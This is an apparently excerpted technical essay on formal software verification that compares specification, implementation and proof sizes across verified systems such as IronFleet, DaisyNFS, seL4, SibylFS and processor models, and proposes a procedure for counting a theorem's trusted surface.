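Bhargavan, who co-founded Cryspen, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He attributed one recent defect to unverified fallback code he had written, and another to an unverified wrapper. He stressed that libcrux was pre-release and that its documentation stated which parts had proofs. Symbolic Software replied with the ML-KEM errors and pointed out that the documentation listed unchecked modules as fully verified. Cryspen fixed the two ML-DSA signature defects in March, according to Symbolic Software (2026). GCVE's advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* credits Kobeissi with reporting two other defects that Cryspen fixed. Bhargavan later told The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories," as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

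Bhargavan reports that in nine years, HACL∗'s developers twice found errors in its specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. The verified code had evidently contained the same errors. Two such cases are few for a library with 135,000 lines of generated code, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed. Users more often found bugs in the library's 1,800 lines of unverified C.

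Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but also found that the two projects differ greatly in how they document their proofs and whether they run them automatically. mlkem-native publishes a list of what its proofs don't establish, starting with whether its formal specifications match the ML-KEM standard.

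## Line counts from verified storage, distributed and operating systems

Distributed systems can have very short specifications because their users don't need to know that more than one machine is involved. *IronFleet* describes two systems that Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues wrote and verified in Dafny at Microsoft Research in 2015. IronRSL runs copies of a program on several machines, so that the service continues if some fail. IronKV is a key-value store that can move busy keys to other machines. The top-level specification of IronRSL has 85 lines, for 2,941 lines of code, and IronKV's has 34, for 1,340 lines of code.

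### One map and one machine

IronKV's specification describes a single table of keys and values, which starts empty. Two operations can apply to it:

- Set: put a value under key k, or remove k, and leave every other entry unchanged.
- Get: give the value under k, or report that there is none, and leave the table unchanged.

In the implementation, each machine holds part of the table and a list of which machine is responsible for each range of keys. To move a range, a machine sends the entries over the network and resends them until the recipient acknowledges them. The proof shows that every key always belongs to exactly one machine or one packet in transit. None of this appears in the specification, because moving a key doesn't change the table.

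These rules don't mention clients, and on their own they would let any value change at any time. Another part of the specification has to connect the table to the packets the machines send. If a mistake made that part always true, the specification would allow the server to send any reply, so a reader has to check that part as carefully as the rules for the table.

The 85-line IronRSL specification requires a replicated program to give the same outputs as a single machine running the program and handling requests one at a time. The program itself determines which outputs count as correct, so meeting the specification doesn't show that the program is right. If a bank uses IronRSL, someone still has to specify or review the banking software.

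In the team's performance tests, the program was a counter that went up by one with each request. In the specification, a request takes one step, which might raise the counter from 7 to 8. The implementation, with three replicas, does roughly the following:

1. A replica converts the bytes of the client's packet into a structured request. A cache of earlier replies saves it from repeating work.
2. One replica, the leader, collects requests into a batch. It may wait a short time for more to arrive.
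3. The leader needs messages from a quorum, here two of the three replicas, before it proposes a batch for the next place in the log. If they show that an earlier leader proposed a batch for that place, it has to propose the earlier batch again.
4. The replicas vote, and a quorum of votes settles the batch.
5. Each replica runs the requests in the batch, and the client gets a reply.

Each replica increments its own copy of the counter, but the specification's counter must go up only once. The proof therefore matches the specification's step to the quorum of votes rather than to any one replica's work. Other code replaces a leader that seems to have failed, deletes old log entries and updates replicas that have fallen behind.

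A single machine with no replicas would also satisfy the 85-line specification. As with optimised cryptography, most of the code serves a purpose the specification omits, which here is surviving failures. Fault tolerance matters only in IronRSL's separate liveness theorem, which states that a client eventually gets a reply if it keeps sending its request to all the replicas and a quorum of them keeps running. The theorem also assumes limits on network delay, bursts of traffic and clock error, and that the replicas in the quorum never run out of memory.

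The liveness part of IronRSL's specification takes 167 lines, about twice as many as the top-level specification. It also relies on 208 lines that define terms such as "always" and "eventually". IronKV's liveness part takes 98 lines and guarantees much less than IronRSL's. Messages between the machines eventually arrive if the network is fair, but a client is not guaranteed an answer.

### The counts side by side

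The other system with separate counts is DaisyNFS, a file server that Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues (2022) present in *Verifying the DaisyNFS concurrent and crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning*. It follows NFS, a standard protocol for using files on another machine. The file operations are written in Dafny and run on a transaction system written in Go and verified in Coq. A transaction is a group of disk reads and writes that takes effect completely or not at all, even if the power fails.

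| System | Specification | Implementation | Proof | Specification ÷ implementation | What the row leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronRSL, top level | 85 | 2,941 | 12,116 | 0.03 | Liveness, statements linking the layers, network interface, shared libraries |
| IronKV, top level | 34 | 1,340 | 7,661 | 0.03 | The same |
| Both IronFleet systems, complete | 1,400 | 5,114 | 39,253 | 0.27 | Dafny, the compiler, Windows |
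| DaisyNFS file operations | 630 | 4,051 | 6,787 | 0.16 | Transaction system, trusted interfaces |
| DaisyNFS transaction system | 932 | 1,669 | 39,000 | 0.56 | File operations, trusted interfaces |
| DaisyNFS, complete | 2,120 | 5,720 | 45,787 | 0.37 | 1,144 lines of unverified Go, both proof tools, the compilers |

Hawblitzel and colleagues say the two top-level specifications are short enough to inspect easily, although other researchers later found bugs in IronFleet. Counting everything the team classes as specification raises the ratio from 0.03 to 0.27. The largest part of the increase is 591 lines describing the interface to the network and operating system. Both systems share these lines, and a third could too, so the complete ratio would probably fall as the team verified more services.

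FSCQ, an earlier verified file system, is not in the table because its published line counts combine code and proof.

### Error codes, threads and crashes

In the DaisyNFS specification, a file is a sequence of bytes and a directory is a map from names to file numbers. The specification omits disk blocks and the three-level index that lets a file grow to 512 gigabytes. To delete a large file, the code removes it from its directory in one transaction and recovers the disk space in later transactions, which have no effect in the specification.

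About half of the 630 lines deal with error codes and file attributes. Chajed and colleagues illustrate this with a simple operation that returns the size of a file. Its specification has four conditions:

- The operation changes nothing.
- It may report a bad file number only if the file doesn't exist.
- It may report a directory only if the number belongs to one.
- If it succeeds, the number belongs to an ordinary file and the result is that file's length.

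Two of the four conditions are about errors. Clients rely on error codes, so a specification that left them out would be shorter but less useful.

The transaction system ties with seL4 for the highest ratio in the table. Its purpose is easy to describe in words, but a formal statement has to define how a program with several threads runs, what a crash erases, and which transactions the guarantee covers. It would not cover a transaction that changed a global variable in memory, for example. This guarantee let the team specify and prove the file operations as if they ran one at a time. The theorem would also apply to other storage systems that use one transaction per operation, so later projects could reuse the 932 lines. But no single tool checks the complete DaisyNFS theorem, so a reader has to confirm that Dafny's description of the transaction system agrees with Coq's.

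Concurrency can also make a sentence in a manual harder to formalise. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, give an example from PikeOS, a commercial microkernel used in aircraft. According to its manual, one system call changes a thread's priority and returns the old priority. But the kernel can interrupt the call partway through, and another thread may then change the same priority, so the call may not return the value the caller expects. The team's formal model therefore splits a system call into separate steps at the points where an interruption can happen, so that one sentence in the manual becomes several transitions in the model.

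Some file-system optimisations lengthen the specification as well as the code. In *seL4*'s fastpath and in cryptographic arithmetic, the faster code gives the same results as the slower code. But the slides *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree* describe an optimisation whose effects users can see after a crash. FSCQ's original specification guaranteed that a new file would survive a crash once the call to create it had returned. A faster design keeps new files in memory until the program requests that everything be written to disk, so a crash can erase them. The old guarantee no longer holds, and the team needs a new specification that states what a crash may undo.

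VeriBetrKV, a verified key-value store, has a guarantee of this weaker kind. According to its project page, *verified betrfs*, the store may return to an earlier state after a crash, but not to one older than the last successful sync, the point at which all changes were safely on disk. A single map can't express this, so the specification also has to track the earlier versions that a crash could bring back. DaisyNFS avoids this complication by writing every change to disk before it replies. Linux's usual ext4 file system gives a weaker guarantee and can be about 60% faster when programs write a lot of data.

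### Why annotation counts are so much higher

Some published figures seem to show that specifications are several times longer than code. In *Specification explosion*, Meyer reports a remark by Stefan Tobies, a lecturer at a Microsoft summer school, that fully verified software needs three lines of specification for each line of program. Baumann and colleagues give similar or higher figures for C code verified with VCC, a tool that reads annotations inside the program. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (Faria and Abreu, 2023) reports a lower ratio for ten small programs.

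| Code | Ratio | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tobies's experience, reported by Meyer | 3 | Lines of specification, apparently including loop invariants, to lines of program |
| Parts of the PikeOS memory manager | 5 | Lines of annotation to lines of C |
| Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor | At most 3 | Annotations to lines of C |
| A separate, simpler hypervisor | 3.1 | 7,700 annotation tokens to 2,500 C tokens |
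| Ten Dafny programs | 1.14 | Specification and proof to code and tests |

A hypervisor is software that runs several operating systems on one machine. The token counts come from the simpler hypervisor, which was verified in another part of the same research project, though they are sometimes presented as figures for Hyper-V.

All five figures mainly measure how much people had to write. They include loop invariants, intermediate assertions and other proof hints, which an auditor can skip. VCC also requires a contract for every function, even a small helper that no user calls. Baumann and colleagues complain that VCC doesn't mark which annotations state requirements and which only help the proof, so nobody can work out a specification-to-code ratio from the PikeOS figure. They suggest putting the requirements in C's header files, which describe a module's interface, and everything else in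 the source files. They call specification "the new bottleneck", but much of the difficulty they describe is in finding helper annotations.

Faria and Abreu count specification separately from help for the verifier. Their ten programs have 403 lines of code, 168 of tests, 290 of specification and 361 of help for the verifier. The ratio of 1.14 is specification plus verifier help, divided by code plus tests. Dividing specification by code alone gives 0.72.

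Even 0.72 is probably too high for someone who only wants to use the programs. For example, a user of the priority queue needs the conditions that inserting x adds x to the contents and that removing an item takes out the largest. But the 290 lines also include conditions on internal data, such as the rule that no item in the queue's internal tree is larger than its parent. A user can skip this rule because it describes only how the program stores the items.

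The ratio also varies widely between these programs, from 0.2 for integer division to 2.1 for finding a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once. The route-finding program has only 32 lines of code but 66 lines of specification. The lines that define a specification's terms raise the ratio more when the program is small, so these results are a poor guide to larger systems.

Meyer's proposed remedies show how much annotation counts can differ from reading effort. If a tool worked out the loop invariants automatically, the three-to-one ratio would fall, but an auditor would have just as much to check. Meyer also proposes describing operations with sets, relations and functions from a standard library, which could shorten the specification itself. The instructions for reproducing the results of *Verus*, a newer verification tool, make the distinction more clearly by treating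 the ratio of proof to code as a measure of the developer's burden.

*Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) argues that comparing proof sizes is meaningless without considering how complete the specifications are, because stronger conditions need longer proofs. The same objection applies to specification-to-code ratios. IronKV's ratio of 0.03 would look less impressive next to that of a system whose specification guaranteed that every client gets an answer.

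### Which systems people choose to verify

Chajed and colleagues chose NFS partly because public documents describe its operations well. They found the expected behaviour of operations less clear in the alternative, FUSE, which lets a file system run as an ordinary program. This choice is direct evidence of the selection effect that follows from Dodds's argument. Even for NFS, the documents describe each operation's arguments and results but not the state that a server keeps, so the team had to define that state.

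The DaisyNFS team also left out some features, such as hard links, which let one file have several names. To include them, the specification would have to count each file's names and require that a file be removed only when its last name is deleted. DaisyNFS reports free disk space, but the team gave this operation no meaningful specification.

Hawblitzel and colleagues wrote new code in a language designed for verification. The PikeOS team verified a product already in use, which they couldn't change. But they started with functions that didn't depend on the hardware or on concurrency, and covered only the single-processor version.

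Size is another limit. The slides *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node* describe ShardStore, a 45,000-line Rust component of Amazon's S3 storage service. ShardStore has almost nine times as much code as the two IronFleet systems together, and its developers chose lighter checks instead of a full proof.

Amazon's replacement for an older authorisation system, which decides who may do what, is a partial exception to this pattern. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, the developers first had to reverse-engineer a formal specification from the existing system, then wrote a faster replacement and proved it correct. Developers can therefore write a precise specification for software that is already in heavy use. But Baumann and colleagues warn that people who work out a specification by reading code may copy the code's mistakes into it.

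## Specifications that are long because the required behaviour is long

Most of the line counts so far come from systems that somebody set out to verify. Researchers have also written formal specifications of interfaces already in wide use, without proving any implementation correct. These specifications are less subject to the selection effect that follows from Dodds's argument, and they run to thousands of lines. Much of their length consists of exceptions, and unrelated exceptions take up space in any notation, as the counting argument showed.

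### TCP and the sockets interface

TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email, turns an unreliable network into a reliable stream of bytes. Programs use it through the sockets interface, a set of C functions such as bind, listen and send. Prose documents called RFCs describe the protocol, but a new program has to work with what other machines actually do. *Engineering with Logic*, by Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues, therefore specifies TCP, the simpler protocol UDP and the sockets interface as FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP implemented them.

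They wrote a first draft from the documents and source code. They then recorded several thousand traces of real machines and used a checker to test whether the specification allowed each one. If it didn't, they either changed the specification or classified the behaviour as a bug. The project, including a second, more abstract specification, took about 11 person-years.

The main specification has 194 rules. Each rule gives a condition under which a machine in state h can take part in an event, such as receiving a message, and end in state h′. Without comments, the rules and their definitions take about 9,000 lines in the proof assistant HOL4. The BSD implementation, the team's main reference for TCP, has 15,000 to 20,000 lines of C. The ratio is between 0.45 and 0.6, close to seL4's 0.56. The comparison is rough because the specification covers differences between three operating systems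 but leaves out some features, such as IPv6.

The typeset specification, including comments, is 386 pages long. The original RFCs for TCP, UDP and ICMP (the protocol for reporting network errors) total 109 pages, but they hardly cover the sockets interface, and many later RFCs changed TCP.

Only 46 of the 194 rules describe messages and internal steps, although one of these, for a message arriving on an open connection, fills about 17 pages. The other 148 describe socket calls. For example, bind, which gives a socket its address and port number, has seven rules. Under one of them, bind returns an error if the socket already has a port, and also in two other situations that apply only to BSD systems.

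The more abstract specification treats a connection as a pair of byte streams and ignores individual messages. This made the network side much simpler, but Bishop and colleagues report that the complexities of the sockets interface remained largely unchanged. Programs can observe those details, so abstraction can't remove them.

### Renaming a file

POSIX is the standard for Unix-like operating systems. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) presents a formal specification of the parts that deal with files. The specification has 5,981 lines, excluding comments, of which 1,103 are formal properties. The specification of DaisyNFS's file operations has 630 lines, but SibylFS also covers hard links, open files and four variants: POSIX itself, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD.

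The call rename(old, new) shows what fills these lines. In the edition of POSIX published by The Open Group (2024), a reader has to judge cases such as these:

- If old and new are two names for the same file, the call succeeds and does nothing, so both names remain.
- If new already exists, the call replaces it. But a directory can replace only an empty directory, and no other kind of file can replace a directory.
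- If either name belongs to a symbolic link, an entry that points to another path, the call acts on the link and not on its target.
- A directory can't move into one of its own subdirectories, and neither path can end in "." or "..".
- A slash at the end of a path is sometimes an error, for example if old is an ordinary file.
- The program needs permission to write to both parent directories. To move a directory, it may also need permission to write to that directory, depending on the system.
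- While the call replaces new, other threads must always find something under that name, either the previous file or its replacement.
- If a program has the replaced file open, the contents must survive until the program closes it.
- If the call fails, any file called new must be unaffected, unless the cause was a hardware error.

The standard also has 16 entries for errors rename must report and three for errors it may report. One entry covers five situations in which a path should name a directory but doesn't, or the reverse.

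Several errors can apply to the same call. If a program tries to rename a file to the name of a non-empty directory, the system can report that the target is a directory (EISDIR) or that it isn't empty. POSIX has two codes for "not empty", EEXIST and ENOTEMPTY. According to GNU's manual, the GNU system always returns ENOTEMPTY here, but some others return EEXIST. A program that checks for only one of these codes may fail on another system.

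Some behaviour contradicts the POSIX standard but has to stay. On Linux, the call pwrite, which writes at a chosen position in a file, ignores that position if the program opened the file for appending. Ridge and colleagues consider it crucial that software moved to or from Linux allows for this. When they first compared OS X with the POSIX variant of their specification, thousands of traces failed, about 5,000 of them for the open call alone. Working out the reasons took four to six weeks.

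A ratio of specification to code would mean little for SibylFS because there is no one codebase to measure the specification against. The team used it to test more than 40 system configurations, and according to lecture notes on MIT's *SibylFS* page, POSIX has no single reference implementation.

### Processor definitions

Processor manuals are far longer than the RFCs. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) cites 6,300 pages for Armv8-A and 4,700 for Intel's processors. It also describes formal models in Sail, a language for defining what processor instructions do. *Fixing the Foundations with Semantics and Capabilities* (Sewell, 2019) gives the size of a model of a later Arm version, Armv8.5-A.

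| Processor architecture | Lines of Sail | Origin of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Armv8.5-A | 125,000 | Translated from Arm's definitions |
| Armv8.3-A, non-public version | 30,000 | Translated from Arm's definitions |
| Armv8.3-A, public version | 23,000 | Translated from Arm's definitions |
| RISC-V | 5,000 | Written by hand |
| CHERI-MIPS | 4,000 | Written by hand |
| MIPS | 2,000 | Written by hand |

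The public Armv8.3-A model has fewer than four lines per page of the manual, but it omits the 32-bit instructions and the rules for how several processors share memory. The fourfold increase from the larger Armv8.3-A model to Armv8.5-A is also hard to interpret, because a tool produced the lines. Part of the increase may come from the translation or from wider coverage.

A single instruction is usually easy to understand. The definition of RISC-V's load instructions, which copy data from memory, takes 17 lines. It covers four data sizes, addresses that are not a multiple of the data size, and addresses that the program is not allowed to use. The models are long because there are many instructions and operating systems need features such as virtual memory and interrupts.

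Optional behaviour also makes a specification longer. RISC-V has a small core and many separate extensions, and it leaves some decisions to the chip's designers. For example, a load from an address that is not a multiple of the data size can either work or raise an exception. The Sail model has settings for such choices, so someone checking software for one chip can ignore the alternatives.

A processor model, like CompCert's semantics of C, can serve many proofs. According to the project page *sail riscv*, Sail can turn one specification into an emulator and into definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean.

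### Allowing several outcomes

These specifications would be longer if they required a single outcome in every case. SibylFS has five groups of checks for rename and accepts an error from any group. An implementation could run the five groups in any of 120 orders, and the specification covers them all because it doesn't choose one.

The TCP specification uses the same method for the number from which a machine starts counting the bytes it sends. An implementation needs an algorithm to choose this number, but the specification takes one line to allow any value.

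The reader then has to check that the specification doesn't allow too much. A machine that started every connection with sequence number zero would satisfy the TCP rule, but an attacker could easily guess the number and use it to forge messages. The specification also lets a machine announce that it accepts only one byte of data per message, in which case each byte would travel with 40 bytes of headers.

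In SibylFS, the risk lies in the operator that combines the five groups of checks. It must mean that the system may report any error that applies. If it instead meant that the system may run any one group of checks, a file system could skip the permission checks and still meet the specification.

SibylFS leaves out hardware errors because they could happen at any time. Adding "any call may fail with a hardware error" would take very little text, but then a file system that failed every call would satisfy the specification. Merging the four platform variants into one loose specification would also save lines, but a file system could then satisfy it while behaving like Linux in one call and like OS X in the next, which would cause problems for programs written for either. Ridge and colleagues instead make the user select a variant.

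Comparing a specification with recorded behaviour mostly shows whether the specification is too strict. SibylFS accepted all but nine of 21,070 traces from standard Linux file systems, but a specification that allowed everything would have accepted all of them. The tests exercised 98% of the specification, but this doesn't show that those lines exclude enough incorrect behaviour.

The faults that SibylFS found are better evidence that it is not too loose. On FreeBSD, for example, one call returned an error but still replaced a symbolic link with a new file. POSIX requires a failed call to leave the file system unchanged, so the specification rejected this behaviour.

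Allowing more outcomes can also make a specification longer, as in the example of the bank that relaxed its rule about payment dates. A real case is readdir, the call that lists a directory one name at a time. Other programs may add or delete files during the listing. An implementation simply returns names from wherever it stores them. The specification has to keep two changing sets:

- names that the listing must still return, because the files have been there since it began;
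- names that it may return or leave out, because somebody added or deleted the files in the meantime.

A directory listing must not repeat a name just because somebody deletes the file. It may repeat the name if somebody then creates another file with that name, so the specification has to track every change since the listing began. Ridge and colleagues consider this specification conceptually more complex than any particular implementation.

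### Necessary detail or historical accident

Bishop and colleagues say that the length of their TCP specification "seems to be inescapable", because they describe TCP as it is rather than in an idealised form. In their view, every detail matters in some circumstances. Nobody can update all the machines on the internet at once, so a new implementation that drops an odd behaviour may not work with old ones.

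They also argue that writing this kind of specification while designing a system could produce cleaner designs. The two claims are compatible because today's users can need a detail that began as an accident of history.

Several of the details do look accidental. In BSD, a socket that is waiting for connections from anyone can have a particular remote address, which the TCP specification permits but labels a bug. Ridge and colleagues describe the treatment of slashes at the end of paths as apparently ad hoc. POSIX also repeats its descriptions of common errors for each function, and the copies had become inconsistent. Ridge and colleagues reported such differences for link, mkdir and open, and the group that maintains the standard resolved them.

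The difference between Arm and RISC-V is the best evidence that redesign can shorten a specification. The RISC-V model that boots Linux has 5,000 lines, while the Armv8.3-A model that boots it has 30,000. Armstrong and colleagues describe RISC-V as much simpler, and its designers were still working on RISC-V when the team wrote the model. But the true difference is probably less than sixfold, because the team wrote the RISC-V model by hand and left out floating-point arithmetic.

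New designs can also need longer specifications. CHERI-MIPS is a research architecture based on MIPS, and its designers used its Sail model during development. That model has twice as many lines as the MIPS model because the new architecture has to do more.

Bishop and colleagues tried their approach on a new protocol for an experimental optical network, working with its designers. They concluded that a system should report its internal choices, such as how much data it is willing to receive, so that a checker can test each step directly. Without this information, their TCP checker had to search through many possible explanations of a trace, and checking about 1,000 traces took 2,500 hours of processor time. Reporting these choices would make a specification easier to test, but they don't show that it would make the specification shorter.

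IronKV's top-level specification is short partly because its designers could choose a simple interface. DaisyNFS was also new code written to go with its specification, but it had to support an existing protocol and its error codes. Designing a system together with its specification therefore helps most when the designers can also choose the interface.

When programs already use an interface, a standard often adds a better design alongside it instead of replacing it. An earlier edition of POSIX added renameat, which lets a program avoid problems if part of a path changes during a call. POSIX also kept rename, and the standard now has three additional error entries for renameat. Shortening the specification would mean removing rename, and every program that uses it would then have to change.

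## Counting everything a correctness theorem depends on

IronFleet's ratio of specification to code rises from 0.03 to 0.27 if we count everything its developers classed as specification. seL4's rises from 0.56 to 0.72 if we add its unverified assembly and boot code. What we count can therefore affect the ratio more than the differences between systems do. A fair count covers the whole trusted surface, which is everything a person must read or trust for a correctness theorem to mean what it seems to mean.

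The ratio also depends on which code is counted. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified seL4, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Counting only the verified lines raises the ratio from 0.56 to 0.65. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* lists sizes for six verified systems, with ratios from 0.22 for CertiKOS, an operating system kernel, to 1.2 for an unnamed system in Rust. It gives only one specification size per system, so readers can't tell how much of the variation comes from differences in counting.

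### A procedure

1. Write out the final theorem as the proof assistant stores it, with all abbreviations expanded.
2. List every defined name in the theorem, then every name in the definitions of those names, and so on until only the basic symbols of the logic remain. Count each definition once, however many others use it.
3. Stop wherever the list reaches the implementation. Nobody has to read that text, but somebody has to confirm that it is the program that will run.
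4. List the axioms, which are statements that the proof uses without proving them.
5. Mark the definitions that describe a programming language or a processor, because they have to agree with a real compiler or chip.
6. Add the code that runs alongside the program without a proof, such as input and output routines.
7. Add the tools that turn the program in the theorem into the program on the machine, such as translators, compilers and build scripts.
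8. Add the proof checker.

Step 3 is necessary because a theorem about a program has to mention the program. Without this step, the list would include every function in the code, and the trusted surface would always be larger than the implementation. Lemmas and invariants that appear only in the proof never enter the list. Step 6 is easy to forget, but HACL∗'s users found more bugs in its small amount of unverified C than anyone found in its specifications.

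The results should stay separate because a line that defines a voting rule and a line of a compiler need different readers, and a total that combines them doesn't measure anything useful.

### A vote-counting program

Suppose a club holds elections in which members rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, and those ballots pass to the next choice, until somebody has more than half the votes. A 400-line program counts the ballots, and someone has proved this invented theorem:

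- For every valid list of ballots b,
- if the program runs on the file encode(b),
- then it stops and prints report(winner(b)).

The procedure might give the following counts:

| Part | Definitions | Lines | Which programs share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | – | 3 | None |
| Ballots and candidates | 3 | 10 | None |
| "Valid" | 2 | 12 | None |
| "Winner" | 5 | 30 | None |
| "Encode" and "report" | 8 | 45 | None |
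| Axiom that the file doesn't change during the count | – | 2 | None |
| Unverified code that opens the file and prints the result | – | 60 | None |
| Build script | – | 18 | None |
| Library definitions of lists and numbers | 12 | 40 | All that use the library |
| Semantics of the programming language | 70 | 600 | All in that language |
| Proof checker | – | 8,000 | All in that proof assistant |

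The three-line theorem depends on 100 definitions, which take 737 lines. Only 97 of those lines concern elections.

The theorem alone is less than 0.01 times as long as the program. But a reviewer has to read 180 lines that are specific to this program, while someone who reviewed the code instead would read 478, because the unverified code and the build script need reading either way. That makes the ratio 0.38. If the first reviewer also has to read the library definitions and the language semantics, the total is 820 lines and the ratio is 1.7. (Both reviewers rely on the compiler and the operating system, so I have left them out of the comparison.)

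A mistake in any of these parts can make the theorem misleading. If "valid" requires ballot numbers to start at 1, and the club numbers its ballots from 0, the theorem doesn't apply to any of the club's elections. Somebody could discover this by checking whether last year's file counts as valid. A mistake in the semantics is harder to discover. If the semantics treats whole numbers as unlimited but the compiler stores them in 16 bits, a candidate's total returns to zero after 65,535 votes. Club elections are too small to reveal this error, though a national election might.

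### Charging for shared parts

If n programs share F lines and each has p lines of its own, the average reading per program is p + F/n lines. For the vote counter, p is 180 and F is 640, so the average falls below the 478 lines of a code review once there are three similar programs. If reviewers also read the 8,000-line checker, it takes 29 programs.

The average is reasonable for planning a large project, but it can mislead an individual reader. It is valid only if somebody has read the shared part, the next reader accepts that person's judgement, and nobody has changed the text since. The first reader of a new language definition has to read all 600 lines, while the thirtieth reads none of them and trusts the earlier readers. A published count would be more useful if it separated the lines specific to the program, the shared lines, and the tools that most people will trust without reading,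 and listed who has reviewed the shared parts.

Proof checkers are a special case because people can check them without reading their code. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) surveys only proof assistants that produce a record of each proof for a small kernel to verify. Anyone can write another kernel and run it on the same record. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's own kernel has about 20,000 lines, and said that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean is not sharp. De Moura's figure was a few thousand. The disagreement matters less because van Doorn also says that two external checkers, lean4lean and nanoda, work well in practice. A false theorem could pass all three only if they had compatible errors or the logic itself were inconsistent.

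A proof can also replace an unfamiliar definition with one that people already trust. Ringer and colleagues specify a program that decides whether a text matches a pattern, such as a*b, which stands for any number of a's followed by a b. The specification takes two lines, but it depends on seven rules for matching and a definition of patterns with six cases. If the rule for repetition didn't require each repeated piece to match the pattern, a* would match every text. To check their rules, Ringer and colleagues connect the program to an existing Coq library about regular languages, the sets of texts that such patterns describe. A reader who trusts the library's definition can then skip the seven rules.

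### Statement size and proof size

Researchers have used the list in step 2 to predict how long proofs will be. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other large Isabelle projects.

They measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. They measured the size of a proof by counting all the lines needed to establish the statement, including the proofs of all the lemmas it uses, because otherwise a one-line consequence of an enormous theorem would seem to need almost no proof. Within each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size.

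This result depends on an adjustment that Matichuk and colleagues made because many statements mention definitions that their proofs don't use. They left those definitions out of the count. For example, a proof that a program sorts people by age works for any way of assigning numbers to people, so it doesn't use the definition of "age", and the adjusted count excludes that definition.

The adjustment makes sense for predicting the length of a proof, but an auditor needs the full count. If "age" were defined as the year of birth, the program would put the oldest people first, and the theorem would still be true.

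Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, applied both measures to an online library of Isabelle proofs as it stood in April 2015. They report these results for three of its largest entries, where an R² of 1 would mean that a quadratic curve fits perfectly:

| Entry | Subject | R², all definitions | R², adjusted | Coefficient of x², adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
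| JinjaThreads | A dialect of Java | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Group-Ring-Module | Algebra | 0.49 | 0.62 | 2.26 |
| Psi_Calculi | A formal language | 0.35 | 0.43 | 4.87 |

The curve for JinjaThreads predicts about 3,100 lines of proof for a statement that depends on 100 definitions, and 8,400 for one that depends on 200. The curve for Group-Ring-Module predicts 24,700 lines for a statement that depends on 100 definitions, eight times as many as the JinjaThreads curve. So even where the quadratic pattern holds, a curve from one project is little use for estimating proof length in another.

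In Psi_Calculi, most statements have nearly the same size because they all mention the language's semantics, whose definition accounts for most of the count. Similarly, if the vote counter's voting rule needed ten definitions instead of five, the total would rise only from 100 to 105. This is another reason to count shared and specific parts separately.

Of the archive's 215 entries, about 50 had an adjusted R² above 0.7, and another 50 were between 0.5 and 0.7. The rest fitted poorly or had too few lemmas to test. The best fits were mainly in software verification, but even among those, the coefficient of x² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. Blanchette and colleagues conclude that statement size alone can't predict proof size. By their count, the archive's 17,909 definitions take 85,808 lines, or just under five lines each, so a statement that depends on 100 typical definitions requires about 480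 lines of reading.

If the quadratic pattern is even approximately right for software, it strengthens the selection effect that follows from Dodds's argument. Klein and colleagues found that effort in the seL4 project grew in proportion to proof length, so doubling the number of definitions behind a theorem could as much as quadruple the work. This gives teams a strong reason to choose systems with small specifications or to leave out features. Klein and colleagues caution that the studies measured different things, and that nobody has yet shown that the number of definitions in a lemma corresponds to specification length.

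*Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* suggests that splitting a system into parts would reduce proof effort. If that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into k equal parts divides the total effort by k. According to the post, this is oversimplified, since the parts' specifications will almost certainly be longer in total than the specification of the whole, and somebody has to prove that the parts work together. Once that proof exists, the extra text adds nothing to the trusted surface, because the parts' specifications are intermediate steps that a reader can skip. The post describes the method as unlikely to work for seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else.

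### Joining proofs across layers

Step 7 can add more to the trusted surface than all the others. A theorem about source code is useful only if the compiler and processor behave as the theorem assumes. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, point out that bugs arise between layers when the developers on each side make slightly different assumptions. They therefore verified an application, its compiler and its processor together in Coq. In outline, a proof of this kind joins three theorems:

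- Program: the specification allows everything the source program can do under the semantics of the source language.
- Compiler: the source program allows everything the compiled machine code can do under the semantics of the processor's instructions.
- Processor: the semantics of the instructions allows everything the circuit can do when it runs machine code.

The specification therefore allows everything the circuit can do when it runs the compiled program. Like CompCert's intermediate languages, the source language and the processor's instructions don't appear in the conclusion, so a reader can skip their definitions. If the compiler proof and the processor proof defined the same instruction differently, Coq would reject the combined proof. The reader still has to check the specification and the definition of the language that describes the circuit, and trust that the physical chip matches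 its design.

The seL4 proof now extends to the binary, so C has become an intermediate language there too. Klein and colleagues point out that their C semantics therefore doesn't have to agree with the C standard.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) later applied this approach to a complete server in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*. They verified all the software on a small computer that changes one bit of stored data when it receives an authenticated network message. They used different languages and tools to write and prove different parts, which included functional programs, C-like code and machine code. Coq then checked a single theorem about the whole system. Trusting the result requires trusting no compiler and no verification tool except Coq's kernel, and machine code is the only language in the theorem.

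Erbsen and colleagues describe the server's specification as covering machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, even though the device stores only one bit. Because the theorem covers the server's input and output, the specification has to define the packets that enter and leave. It also has to include the mathematics needed to define an authenticated message.

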